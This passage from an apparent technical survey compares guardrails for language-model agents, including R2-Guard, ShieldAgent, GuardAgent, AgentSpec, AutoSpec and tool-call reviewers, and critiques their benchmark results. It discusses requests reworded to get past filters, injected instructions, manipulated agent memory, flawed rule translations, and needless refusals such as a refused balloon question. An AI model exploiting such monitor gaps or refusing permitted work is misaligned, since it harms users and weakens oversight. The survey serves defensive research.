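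Small scores also add up. Suppose that a harmless request scores 0.2 for "unsafe" and 0.05 for each of the 35 categories. If every rule had a weight of 5.57, the average that Kang and Li report for their learned weights, the direct rules alone would raise the "unsafe" score to 0.60. Keeping the classifiers' old threshold after adding the rules would therefore be a mistake, but a developer could compensate with a higher one.

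### What indirect rules contribute

Indirect rules can make the system less likely to take harm scores at face value. Suppose that "self-harm instructions" and "self-harm" each have a direct rule, and that an indirect rule links them. All three rules have a weight of 2, and "unsafe" starts at 0.4.

| Score for self-harm instructions | Score for self-harm | P(unsafe), direct rules only | P(unsafe), with the indirect rule |
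|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.745 | 0.679 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.883 |

The indirect rule reverses part of the increase when the two scores conflict and adds slightly to it when they agree. This widens the gap between the doubtful case and the clear one, and AUPRC is higher when a system ranks such cases correctly.

A badly chosen indirect rule can do harm in the same way. One of the 17 is "criminal planning implies violence", but the phishing request from the office assistant is criminal planning without violence. Suppose it scores 0.8 for criminal planning, 0.05 for violence and 0.4 for "unsafe", and every rule has a weight of 5.57. With only these two categories, the direct rules raise the "unsafe" score to 0.78. Adding the indirect rule lowers it to 0.46, so the phishing request falls below a threshold of 0.5. Another rule on the list treats an intent to self-harm as evidence against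 a request for instructions, although a person in crisis could easily express both in one message.

### From billions of worlds to a few thousand

With n statements there are 2ⁿ possible worlds, so each new category doubles the computation. The 35 categories plus "unsafe" would give 2³⁶ worlds, or about 69 billion.

Kang and Li reduce the number by clustering. In their graph, each category is a point and each indirect rule is a link, and an algorithm divides the graph into groups with few links between them. The reasoning component processes one group at a time and carries the updated "unsafe" score to the next. They call this structure a probabilistic circuit. The term covers a broad family of models that allow exact calculations with a manageable amount of computation, and *Probabilistic Circuits* (Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck, 2020) uses it as a common framework for these models.

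Dividing the categories into groups makes the number of worlds a sum of small powers of two instead of one enormous power. None of the published rules links categories from different classifiers, so the categories can be divided by classifier into groups of 11, 6, 6 and 12. With "unsafe" added to each group, that makes 4,096 + 128 + 128 + 8,192 = 12,544 worlds. This division loses nothing, because the groups affect each other only through "unsafe", and each group multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by its own ratio. Separating two linked categories would lose the rule between them.

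Kang and Li found that clustering cut the reasoning time per text from 0.1123 to 0.0062 seconds, with no change in average accuracy. The whole system took 1.35 seconds, compared with 1.34 for Llama Guard alone, so nearly all of the delay comes from the classifiers. With three lighter classifiers, the system took about 0.4 seconds and still beat Llama Guard on all three test sets that Kang and Li tried.

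### Learning weights from simulated scores

Someone has to choose the rule weights. If labelled examples are available, the system can learn them by adjusting the weights until its verdicts match the labels. Kang and Li also offer a method that needs no real data, which they call pseudo-learning:

1. A program draws random scores between 0 and 1 for every category.
2. It discards combinations that contradict an indirect rule, such as a score above 0.5 for self-harm instructions with one below 0.5 for self-harm.
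3. It labels a combination "unsafe" if any category scores above 0.5, and "safe" otherwise.
4. It adjusts the weights so that R2-Guard's output matches these labels as closely as possible.

The labels in step 3 come from the highest score, the simple method that R2-Guard is supposed to improve on. The weights therefore can't contain new information about which categories are dangerous. They are mostly large and similar, with a mean of 5.57 and a standard deviation of 0.82.

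Learning the rule weights may not be worth the effort. On OpenAI's moderation test set, pseudo-learning gave an AUPRC of 0.927, while setting every weight to 10 gave 0.931 and setting every weight to 1,000 gave 0.928. At a weight of 1,000, the rules are effectively strict logic, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the classifier scores. The soft rules that distinguish Markov logic therefore add nothing measurable on this test set.

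### Results on chat moderation

Kang and Li tested R2-Guard on six sets of chat messages. The later version adds two more sources of scores. The figures are average AUPRC.

| System | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.772 | 0.772 |
| Several classifiers, highest score | 0.816 | 0.833 |
| The same classifiers with rules | 0.869 | 0.882 |

Comparing the last two rows is the fairest test of the rules, which add about 5 points in both versions. The first row uses the original 2023 Llama Guard, so it is mostly of historical interest.

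Kang and Li also tried each type of rule separately. Direct rules alone scored 0.841, barely above the 0.833 from taking the highest score, so most of the gain appears only when the indirect rules are present. According to the formula, using indirect rules alone or setting every rule's weight to zero should leave the classifiers' "unsafe" score unchanged. But on OpenAI's test set, indirect rules alone scored 0.275 and zero weights scored 0.854. The two experiments must have differed in some other way, which makes it harder to say how much each type of rule contributes.

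R2-Guard's most impressive results are on harmful requests reworded automatically to get past a filter. Across six variants, it detected 98.7% on average, compared with 61.9% for Llama Guard and 74.7% for taking the highest score. But the test contained only harmful requests, and R2-Guard flagged anything that scored above 0.5. Because direct rules can only raise scores, one would expect a high detection rate at a fixed threshold whether or not the rules help to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Without a false-positive rate at the same threshold, the 98.7% is weak evidence of how R2-Guard would perform in an office.

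Detection was also much lower when the rewording changed the meaning of the request. R2-Guard caught 58.1% of requests reworded by one method and 37.5% by another, while Llama Guard caught 49.1% and 10.1%. Kang and Li argue that some of the rewritten requests are less harmful, so a filter is right to let them through. This is a fair objection, but it means the true miss rate for these two methods is unknown.

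### TwinSafety's paired prompts

Kang and Li built a test set called TwinSafety to see whether guard models respond to meaning or only to alarming words. It pairs safe and unsafe texts that share most of their wording. In one pair, the speaker asks for the chemical formula of cocaine (safe) or where to find cocaine (unsafe). In another, the speaker wants to kill everyone with knives in a video game (safe) or in a village (unsafe).

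The seven kinds of pair differ in how much of the text they depend on. Some hide a harmful claim in a long, respectable paragraph. Others depend on a phrase, such as a proverb about killing birds that the other text in the pair uses literally, or on one word, such as the name of a pornography site.

In the 2025 version, the average score across all systems was lower on TwinSafety than on any of the other five sets. R2-Guard scored 0.781, while guessing would score about 0.5 because half the texts are unsafe. Taking the highest harm score from the classifiers R2-Guard uses gave only 0.642, but one of those classifiers, Aegis, scored 0.773 by itself. On these pairs, the rules mainly avoided the loss caused by taking the highest harm score, and R2-Guard beat Aegis alone by only 0.008.

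The TwinSafety pairs also test moderation of content rather than of instructions. The unsafe twin of the proverb states that Sarah killed a bird for fun. A moderator might reasonably remove that statement, but it isn't an instruction. A version of TwinSafety for agents would need pairs such as "delete the old backups" and "delete the only backup", which differ in the effect of the action.

### What an agent would need

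R2-Guard can use only the information in its scores. On one of the legal tests in *Poly-Guard* (2025), a dataset built on written policies from different fields, Microsoft's Azure content filter got an F1 of 0 in all six risk categories, while Llama Guard 4 averaged 0.53. If every category score is close to zero, every bracket in the odds formula is close to 1, and the rules have almost no effect.

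A fixed rule can also be wrong for a particular job. One of the 35 direct rules, "personal data implies unsafe", may suit a public chatbot, but an office assistant handles personal data all day. If a request to email staff their payslips scored 0.2 for "unsafe" and 0.9 for personal data, this rule, with a weight of 5.57, would raise the "unsafe" score to 0.71. An advantage of written rules is that the company could delete this one without retraining anything.

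Adding a category requires a new classifier as well as new rules. Kang and Li added hate, sexual content, harassment and violence one after another without retraining the reasoning component, but each category needed its own classifier. A company worried about unapproved payments could quickly write the rule "unapproved payment implies unsafe", but would still have to find or train a classifier that recognises such payments.

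Kang and Li think a guardrail is unlikely to meet entirely new kinds of harm, because laws and company policies already define the categories. This is plausible for chat but seems wrong for agents, since the disk-space request belongs to none of the 35 categories. They acknowledge that R2-Guard can't express rules about time, such as "Ask the user before deleting anything", and agents need many of these. Kang and Li didn't test R2-Guard on agent tasks.

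### Later systems that combine scores and logic

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses logical rules that can also support answering a request. A language model first drafts a reply to the user. A second copy of the model then judges a list of predicates, which are statements such as "the request is about a figurative expression" or "the reply refuses". Its scores for the words "True" and "False" are used to give each predicate a probability. Rules written in ProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities, combine these probabilities. Some rules define harmful help and others define a needless refusal.

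When the model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, PL-Guard's predicates gave a probability of 0.87 that the reply was a refusal and 0.62 that the context was harmless. The product is 0.54, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so PL-Guard prompted the model to answer. R2-Guard has no rule that could correct a refusal in this way. A drawback of multiplying is that a rule doesn't fire when its two conditions are each 70% likely, because the product is only 0.49.

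PL-Guard also keeps many weak signals from adding up by acting on the single strongest rule instead of a total over all rules. Chatterji and colleagues noticed that with a total, a longer rule list would raise the violation score even when no individual rule had much support. They tested PL-Guard on 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts for chatbots.

| Method | Harmful help on unsafe prompts | Needless refusal on safe prompts |
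|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Model reviewer | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard gave harmful help on one prompt, compared with 12 for the model reviewer, but it also refused 36 safe prompts, compared with the reviewer's 13. This may be a good trade-off for a tool that can move money, though the test involved no tools and another language model graded the replies. More detailed rules helped only slightly. Increasing the number of predicates from 4 to 16 reduced harmful help from four prompts to one, and increasing it to 24 did not reduce it further.

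Chatterji and colleagues discuss only one failure in detail. A user asked how to get another person's official record, and the model estimated a 0.06 probability that the request was harmful. The rules correctly calculated a very low risk from this mistaken estimate. Because PL-Guard keeps every intermediate probability, Chatterji and colleagues could trace the mistake and propose new predicates for other people's records and for the user's authority to see them. They also point out that directing the user to the right government office was arguably a safe answer.

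*ConceptGuard* (2025) replaces the category scores with features inside the language model. Each feature counts as true if its activation exceeds a threshold, and the filter blocks a prompt when any one of several combinations of features is true. The rules use ordinary logic without probabilities. The filter doesn't need a separate classifier for each category, but it treats an activation just below the threshold the same as no activation.

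The best evidence that logical structure helps comes from work on images. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) presents GUARDEN, which turns written safety rules into executable logic, including their conditions and exceptions. Its F1 averages 78.7 across four fields, 9.8 points above the strongest competing systems. It scores 26.8 points higher than a model given only the rule text and 17.2 points higher than a system that checks a flat list of conditions. Most of R2-Guard's rules connect only two statements, so they have little of this structure.

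Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained guard models on the same data with and without written reasoning in ordinary language, and found that the reasoning didn't improve accuracy. This conflicts with the gains Liu and colleagues reported for GuardReasoner. Na suggests that current moderation benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. If so, R2-Guard's 5-point gain may also come more from a better way of averaging scores than from logic. Kang and Li's comparisons don't include an ordinary regression fitted to the same classifier scores, which could have tested this.

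For agents, weighted rules are probably more promising for judging actions, where a predicate can describe a payee, a file or a missing confirmation. The ShieldAgent guardrail applies the same kind of logic to agents' actions.

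## Turning written policies into rules that test an action

Software can't apply a company policy such as "Do not delete records without confirmation" until someone has decided which tool calls delete something, which files are records and what counts as confirmation. Guard models trained on harm categories don't help much with such rules. Xiang, Zheng and colleagues found in *GuardAgent* (2024) that Llama Guard caught only 3% and 2% of the violations in two tests of hospital and website rules.

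Three systems turn written policies into tests that a computer can run on an agent's action. GuardAgent writes a new program for each case, ShieldAgent converts the whole policy document into logical rules in advance, and AgentSpec gives developers a small language for writing their own rules.

### GuardAgent's programs

GuardAgent is itself an agent built on a language model. It receives the written rules, a description of the agent it protects, the user's input and the agent's log, and then works in three steps:

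1. The model writes a plan. For the deletion policy, the plan would pick out the relevant rule, look for a confirmation in the user's messages, and note which record the agent wants to delete.
2. The model turns the plan into a short Python program, using ready-made functions from a toolbox.
3. The software runs the program. If the program crashes, the model gets up to three attempts to repair it.

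For the first two steps, the model also sees similar past cases as examples. A program for the deletion policy might look like this:

```
rules  = {"delete record": {"info": "confirmed", "operator": "==", "value": True}}
facts  = {"confirmed": False}
denied, reason = check_rule(rules, facts)
```

The last line always gives the same result for the same inputs, but the model wrote the two lines above it, including the statement that the user hasn't confirmed.

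Xiang and colleagues built two benchmarks. One has 316 questions for a hospital database agent, where doctors, nurses and administrators are allowed to see different data. The other has 200 web tasks with six rules, such as a minimum age for booking a hotel. With GPT-4 as the model, GuardAgent judged 98.7% of the hospital cases and 90.0% of the web cases correctly. GPT-4 without the code step scored 97.5% and 82.5%.

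The code helped most in identifying exactly which data a user wasn't allowed to see. GuardAgent did this correctly for 97.5% of the forbidden hospital questions, compared with 67.9% for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 alone mixed up columns that had the same name in different databases, which a program can easily keep apart.

Better models may have made the code less useful. In *AGrail*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) later gave GPT-4o the web rules and one example, and it judged 99.0% of the cases correctly without writing code. They didn't run GuardAgent with GPT-4o, so the code might still have helped.

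Xiang and colleagues also tried putting the rules in the protected agent's own instructions. With GPT-4, the hospital agent then answered only 3.2% of the permitted questions correctly. An outside check avoids this problem, but it can still raise false alarms. Xiang and colleagues report that GuardAgent left every permitted task unaffected, but this can't be right for all the models they tried. With Llama 3.1, the precision and recall in the same table imply that it blocked 14 of the 100 permitted web actions.

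A check on deletions would also have to run before the agent acts. In the hospital test, GuardAgent reviewed the log after the agent had run its query. That is acceptable for reading data, since the guardrail can still withhold the answer, but it would be too late to prevent a deletion.

### ShieldAgent's rulebook

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, do most of the translation before the agent starts work. The preparation has four steps:

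1. GPT-4o extracts each policy from the handbook, along with its definitions, its scope and the passage it came from.
2. GPT-4o translates the policy into temporal logic. The deletion policy becomes "NOT user_confirmed IMPLIES NOT delete_record".
3. GPT-4o refines vague rules. It splits compound rules and replaces predicates that nobody could observe, so "confirmation" might become "the user answered yes to a message naming the record".
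4. The system merges duplicates and groups the rules by action, so that a deletion calls up the rules about deleting but not those about buying.

Human experts can then review the result. To find the rules that most need refinement, the system measures how similar in meaning each predicate is to the others. Chen and colleagues noticed that useful predicates tend to be specialised, so they treat a predicate that resembles many others as probably vague.

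Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. A rule can then constrain the order of events in a run, for example by requiring a confirmation before a deletion.

These time operators are easy to misuse. As Chen and colleagues define "until", the rule "no deletion until confirmation" also requires that a confirmation eventually arrives, so a run in which nobody confirms and nothing is deleted would break it. And once the user has confirmed one deletion, the rule permits all later ones. ShieldAgent may not rely much on these operators, since Chen and colleagues' deletion rule doesn't use them, and neither do the sample rules they print from GitLab's company handbook.

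When the agent proposes a deletion, ShieldAgent retrieves the deletion rules and plans how to check whether each predicate is true. It can search the run's history, ask a small fine-tuned model a yes-or-no question, or send content to a moderation service. Ordinary code then tests each rule, and ShieldAgent saves successful plans to reuse in similar cases.

### The relative safety condition

To reach a verdict, ShieldAgent compares two possible worlds that differ only in whether the agent acts. As in Kang and Li's R2-Guard, Markov logic makes a world more probable the more rule weight it satisfies. The action can go ahead only if

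P(act) − P(do not act) ≥ ε

where the developer sets the threshold ε. Chen and colleagues compare the two worlds because the probability of a single world is usually unstable, and a fixed threshold on it could cause many false alarms.

Suppose the user hasn't confirmed, and the only relevant rule is the deletion rule, with a weight of 1.5. Deleting breaks the rule, so that world gets a factor of e⁰ = 1. Not deleting satisfies it, so the other world gets e^1.5 = 4.48. Dividing each factor by their sum gives

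P(act) = 1 / 5.48 = 0.18 and P(do not act) = 4.48 / 5.48 = 0.82

The difference is −0.64, so with ε at 0 the guardrail blocks the deletion. If the user has confirmed, both worlds satisfy the rule and each has a probability of 0.5, so the difference is 0 and the deletion can go ahead.

ε decides how much rule-breaking the guardrail tolerates:

| Total weight of the rules the action breaks | P(act) − P(do not act) | Verdict at ε = 0 | Verdict at ε = −0.5 |
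|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Allow | Allow |
| 0.5 | −0.24 | Block | Allow |
| 1.5 | −0.64 | Block | Block |

If every rule is a prohibition, the difference can't rise above 0. With ε at 0, breaking any rule with a positive weight blocks the action, so the size of the weights matters only when ε is negative. At −0.5, an action is blocked only if the rules it breaks have a total weight of more than about 1.1, so the agent can break one minor rule but not several at once. Chen and colleagues suggest a higher ε where safety is more critical. With prohibitions alone, though, any ε above 0 would block even the confirmed deletion, because no rule counts in its favour.

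The probabilities in this formula don't reflect doubt about the facts, because ShieldAgent sets each predicate to true or false before the calculation starts. An unclear reply from the user therefore counts as much as a signed form if the model classifies it as a confirmation. R2-Guard, by contrast, carries a classifier's score, such as 0.6, through the whole calculation.

Chen and colleagues also include rules that link facts to each other, such as "private data is restricted data", to make the system more robust to mistaken predicates. But once the facts are fixed, a rule that doesn't mention the action affects both worlds equally and cancels out of the comparison. Such rules therefore can't help in the formula as written, though they may help elsewhere in the system.

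### ShieldAgent's test results

Chen and colleagues created a benchmark of 3,110 runs by a web agent, half of them safe. They produced the unsafe runs by manipulating either the agent's memory or the web pages it read. The unsafe runs fall into seven risk categories: access, content, hallucination, failure to follow instructions, operational limits, common errors such as endless loops, and long-term risks. The benchmark covers six web environments, including a shop, a forum, a map service and GitLab. Every method in the comparison received the same policies. The figures below are averages over the two kinds of manipulation.

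| Method | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Recall of violated rules | Queries to GPT-4o | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 1 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o, one rule at a time | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 29.3 | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 14.2 | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 10.4 | 32.5 |

ShieldAgent is clearly the best of the four. Its headline figure of 90.1% is the share of violated rules that it identified. Its recall for unsafe runs must be about 87%, since half the runs are safe and its accuracy is 91.1%. Its other headline figure, 64.7% fewer model queries, is the saving over asking about one rule at a time. The saving over GuardAgent is 27%.

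The benchmark also gives ShieldAgent an advantage, because Chen and colleagues aimed each manipulation at a policy that their own pipeline had extracted. If GPT-4o missed a rule in the handbook, the benchmark would contain no run designed to break it.

Results were much weaker in a live test, where each guardrail advised the agent step by step. Chen and colleagues measured the share of successfully completed tasks that complied with the policies. Averaged over the six environments, it was 45% without a guardrail, 54% with GuardAgent and 64% with ShieldAgent. On GitLab, it rose from 23% to 51% with ShieldAgent, so about half of the completed tasks still broke a policy. A company should probably expect results closer to these than to the 91%.

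ShieldAgent also had an accuracy of 86.9% on runs based on AgentHarm. Chen and colleagues state in a caption that they shifted the individual AgentHarm figures up or down by 0.1, but they don't explain why. The change is too small to affect the comparison.

### AgentSpec's triggers, conditions and responses

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, leave the translation to a person, or to a model whose rules a person can approve. An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. The deletion policy could be:

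```
rule @confirm_deletion
trigger delete_record
check !user_confirmed
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before the agent calls the deletion tool, the software runs a function called user_confirmed. If the function returns "false", the software shows the user the planned action and waits for a decision. A rule can instead stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the agent's model reconsider. Rules can also run after a tool returns a result or when the agent finishes.

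A cautious company could remove the condition and have the software request the user's confirmation before every deletion. No model would then have to judge whether an earlier message was a confirmation. However, users would have to confirm even deletions they had already approved in the conversation.

Wang and colleagues first tested hand-written rules. A coding agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run a program for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report "over 90%", which holds if one excludes two categories where the agent's programs lacked the expected flaw. On inspection, they judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless. The test did not measure how well the rules catch the deletion of sensitive files, since the agent refused all 30 instructions to do this.

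With a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task, and the robot's completion rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented every traffic violation. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules after seeing descriptions of the risks, so these results show that the language can express the necessary rules, but they are weaker evidence that the rules would catch hazards nobody had described.

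OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules that were useful but less reliable. They caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot, precision was 95.6% and recall 71.0%. (Wang and colleagues also describe the 95.6% as the share of risky cases stopped, which the recall figure contradicts.)

Some rules were too narrow and others too broad. Some of the coding agent's rules protected only the files that appeared in o1's examples. For the robot, o1 turned a vague guideline about dangerous pouring into a ban on all pouring, including watering a plant. A model given the deletion policy could make similar mistakes by protecting only the folders in its examples or by forbidding all deletion.

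AgentSpec is by far the fastest of the three systems. Loading a rule takes about 1.4 milliseconds, and evaluating its conditions takes between 1 and 3 milliseconds. These times assume the conditions are ordinary code. Waiting for a user or a language model takes much longer.

### Revising rules from experience

Agents change after a company has written its rules, as developers add tools and switch models. AGrail and AutoSpec both update their checks as the agent works.

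AGrail stores its checks in ordinary language and uses two copies of a language model to update and apply them. When the agent proposes an action, the first copy looks up the checks stored for similar actions and revises or adds to them. The second copy discards checks that are redundant, wrong or likely to block legitimate work. It then runs the remaining checks, using tools if necessary, and stores the result for next time.

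The tools are valuable in cases like the disk-space request. In one example from Luo and colleagues, an agent is about to move a file to a folder that already contains a file of the same name. AGrail runs a tool that checks the folder, finds the conflict and stops the move, even if the agent never checked the folder.

Luo and colleagues tested AGrail on ordinary-looking commands that cause damage because of the state of the machine. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AGrail let 5% of the harmful actions through and allowed 95.6% of normal ones. The same model with only a prompt let 20% of the harmful actions through and allowed 50% of normal ones. Some of the improvement presumably comes from AGrail's tools rather than its memory.

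The memory has a clearer effect in a separate test on the website rules. With GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, accuracy rose from 68% without memory to 84% when AGrail could update its memory during the test. But the results also depended on the order of the cases. Over three random orders, GPT-4o-mini averaged 73%, with a spread of about 8 points, while Claude stayed near 99%. Two companies with the same policy and the same weak model could therefore get noticeably different guardrails.

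AutoSpec keeps its rules in formal logic. In June 2026, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, presented it as a way to repair AgentSpec rules using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It repeats four steps:

1. It applies the current rules to the labelled runs and collects the false alarms and the misses.
2. A logic-learning program finds the smallest combination of existing predicates that separates the missed cases from the false alarms.
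3. The system proposes edits: adding a condition, adding an exception, dropping a condition or adding another rule.
4. It keeps the edit that most improves F1, and stops when no edit helps.

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that flags every destructive file command. Users label deletions of temporary files as safe, so AutoSpec adds an exception for them. The rule still misses deletions made through a different function, so AutoSpec adds a second rule for that function.

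Ma and colleagues started with AgentSpec rules written by experts for coding agents and household robots. The coding rules caught 37 of 38 unsafe runs but raised 31 false alarms. The robot rules raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs, although Wang and colleagues had reported that their robot rules stopped every hazard. The two studies used different agents and labels, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that expert rules can work perfectly on one set of cases and poorly on another.

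Ma and colleagues report F1 scores of 98.0 for coding and 93.3 for the robot after revision. These are probably too high. The paper describes the test runs as separate from the training runs, but the robot test contained all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset. When AutoSpec learned from 70% of the tasks, its F1 on the other 30% was 95.7 for coding and 84.2 for the robot. Even the coding score may be too high, because the model that wrote the safe programs was told to avoid triggering the security predicates.

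AutoSpec can only combine predicates already in its library, which has 16 to 24 for each domain. If the library has no predicate for "the user has confirmed" or "this is the only copy", AutoSpec's edits cannot create one. Ma and colleagues point out that developers can at least use the remaining errors to see where a new predicate would help.

The source of the labels is a more worrying weakness, because Ma and colleagues propose using the approvals that people give while the agent works. Someone who approves actions without reading them would teach AutoSpec to add exceptions for dangerous ones, so a person should review each new exception before it takes effect. The format of the rules makes this review fairly easy. In a small study, ten practitioners compared AutoSpec's rules with a language model's explanations of its verdicts. They preferred the rules in 101 of 120 comparisons and rated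 the other 19 as ties.

### Are these checks deterministic?

Xiang and colleagues argue that GuardAgent can follow a safety rule deterministically by running code, and Ma and colleagues list deterministic decisions among the advantages of symbolic rules. A deterministic check always gives the same verdict for the same action and circumstances. For the deletion policy, only the last of three steps is deterministic.

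| Step | GuardAgent | ShieldAgent | AgentSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the sentence into a rule | Model, for each case | Model, in advance | Person or model, in advance |
| Decide whether the user has confirmed | Model | Model or other tool | Function, model or the user |
| Apply the rule | Code | Code | Code |

Even the people who build these systems can easily make mistakes in the first step. ShieldAgent's instructions to GPT-4o include a model answer that translates the policy "only authorized users can access personal data" as "authorised and has a legitimate need IMPLIES access personal data". This reverses the logic, requiring authorised users to access the data and placing no restriction on anyone else. If GPT-4o translated the deletion policy in the same way, the rule would be "user_confirmed IMPLIES delete_record". An unconfirmed deletion would break no rule, so the difference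 in the safety condition would be 0 and the guardrail would allow the deletion at ε = 0.

GuardAgent's published instructions contain a similar reversal. Under one rule, an unvaccinated user can't book a flight, but the condition beside it requires "vaccine == false". A program that followed this condition exactly would reject vaccinated travellers and accept unvaccinated ones. Xiang and colleagues nevertheless report good results for the rule. If GPT-4 received the printed text, it must have applied the sentence rather than the condition, which helped here but isn't deterministic rule-following.

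Errors of this kind don't cause a crash, so GuardAgent's repair step never starts. GuardAgent can also reach a wrong verdict when the rule is correct. With GPT-4, it did worst on a rule about searching for films and music, because the model failed to connect some requests with the rule.

Formal proof can remove some of these errors. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a language model translates a policy into a formal specification in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The model then writes the code for each check and a proof that the code matches the specification. People need to review only the specification, because Lean verifies the rest. The checks run before any tool call that changes data. With this kind of supervision, a small open model's task completion on a telephone-support benchmark rose from 32% to 87%.

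But the proof doesn't cover the facts that go into the check. Bhat and colleagues state that their guarantee holds "modulo any LLM-based variable extraction errors". If a model misreads "I'll confirm later" as a confirmation, a proved rule will still allow the deletion.

How deterministic a check is depends mainly on its predicates. Software can read a payee, an amount or a file path directly from the tool call, so a rule such as "no payment above $10,000" can be fully deterministic. Checking whether a user has confirmed an action requires interpretation if the evidence is a conversation, but not if it is a click on a button. Companies that want reliable rules should probably put more effort into recording such facts than into improving the rules' logic.

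### What a policy leaves out

Suppose the user asks the assistant to delete the records of a customer who left in March. The assistant selects the wrong customer and asks, "Shall I delete these records?" The user says yes. The user did confirm, the rule is correct and the safety condition gives 0, so the guardrail allows the deletion. The policy contains nothing about which customer the user meant. A confirmation message that included the customer's name might have prevented the mistake, but only because the user would have checked the name.

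An example from Wang and colleagues has the same gap. A user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. Their rule requires confirmation unless the payee is a verified family member, so it would stop the agent from paying a new colleague called Bob by mistake. But if the user meant the colleague and the agent chose the son, the payment would go through without confirmation. Similarly, a rule that allows payments only to approved suppliers wouldn't stop the agent from paying a real supplier ten times the amount due.

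ShieldAgent is 93% to 95% accurate in the benchmark category for failures to follow the user's instructions. But if a handbook said "Follow the user's instructions", the rule for that sentence would need a predicate such as "this action matches the instruction", and deciding whether the predicate is true is the problem the rule was meant to solve. A logical check can catch an action on the wrong customer only if it has a rule derived from the user's own instruction that names the right customer.

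## Model reviewers that compare a planned action with the request

If an assistant deletes the wrong customer's records after the user carelessly answers "yes", it breaks no company policy. A check can catch this mistake only by comparing the planned deletion with the user's request. The most direct way is to have a second language model, called a reviewer here, read both. The same reviewer can check payments, deletions and emails without anyone writing rules first.

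The reviewer gets the usual inputs of an action check and works out what the proposed step would do and whether the request calls for it. It then writes a verdict, usually with a reason. Depending on the verdict, the software carries out the step, ends the run, returns the reason to the agent, or asks the user.

In the wrong-customer case, the request mentions someone who left in March, but the proposed call contains the number of a customer who is still active. If the history shows which number belongs to whom, the reviewer has enough information to detect the mismatch, though it may still miss it.

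### Reviewing a whole plan

Safiron, which Huang, Hua and colleagues presented in 2025, reviews the agent's complete plan before any of it runs. A plan reviewer can flag a problem in a later step before the agent has taken the first, when there is nothing to undo.

Huang and colleagues trained Safiron on synthetic examples from a system called AuraGen. According to *DRAFT* (2026), AuraGen writes harmless runs, inserts a risk of a chosen type and difficulty, and uses a reward model to filter out poor examples. It could, for instance, take a plan for paying suppliers and add a payment to an outsider. The examples need no manual labeling because AuraGen inserts the risks itself. However, an inserted risk may look quite different from a mistake an agent makes by itself.

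*StepGuard* (2026), which presents a competing guard model, points out that AuraGen labels only whole plans and doesn't model what the tools return at each step. This matters for the disk-space request, where the plan looks fine until a tool result reveals the backup.

In *ToolSafe*, Mou and colleagues tested Safiron on individual tool calls, alongside TS-Guard, a guard model they built to check such calls. The test calls came from three sources, including Agent Security Bench (ASB), which combines ordinary tasks with injected instructions. They report recall and accuracy, which together with the numbers of safe and unsafe calls give the false-positive rates below.

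| Source of the runs | Safiron: recall | Safiron: false-positive rate | TS-Guard: recall | TS-Guard: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 32% | 17% | 97% | 46% |
| ASB | 33% | 31% | 94% | 4% |
| AgentDojo | 56% | 23% | 89% | 7% |

On ASB, Safiron flagged safe calls almost as often as unsafe ones, so it did hardly better than guessing. The test is unfair to a model trained on whole plans, but it shows that a good plan reviewer can't simply be reused to check individual actions.

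### Reviewing each tool call

TS-Guard writes a short analysis and then gives its three answers, on the request, on any link to an injected instruction and on the call itself. Mou and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on 2,193 labelled calls, with the reward

reward = 1 − (number of wrong answers) / 3

A model that rates a call correctly but misjudges the request earns only two thirds of the reward. Rewarding all three answers produced fewer false positives than rewarding only the safety rating.

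The ASB result probably overstates TS-Guard's performance, because 1,520 of the training calls came from other parts of ASB. AgentHarm and AgentDojo supplied no training data, so the results on them are better evidence. The false-positive rate on AgentHarm is high, at 46%, but many of these false alarms may be harmless steps towards a harmful goal, such as looking up an address before sending a threat. Blocking those steps does little harm, since the agent shouldn't be doing the job at all.

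### Allowed, unrelated or unsafe

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) distinguishes off-task actions from dangerous ones in agents that operate a desktop computer, since an action can be either without being the other. Its reviewer chooses one of three labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example for the disk-space request |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | A suitable next step towards the user's task | List the largest folders |
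| Unrelated | Doesn't advance the task but creates no material risk | Open the calendar |
| Unsafe | Would cause or enable a serious side effect that the task doesn't require | Delete the only backup |

*OSGuard* labels an action that is both off-task and dangerous as "unsafe" rather than off-task. The "unsafe" label also covers acting on the wrong target, so it would apply to an action on the wrong customer's records. All the instructions in *OSGuard* are harmless, so the labels don't test whether a reviewer can recognise an unacceptable request.

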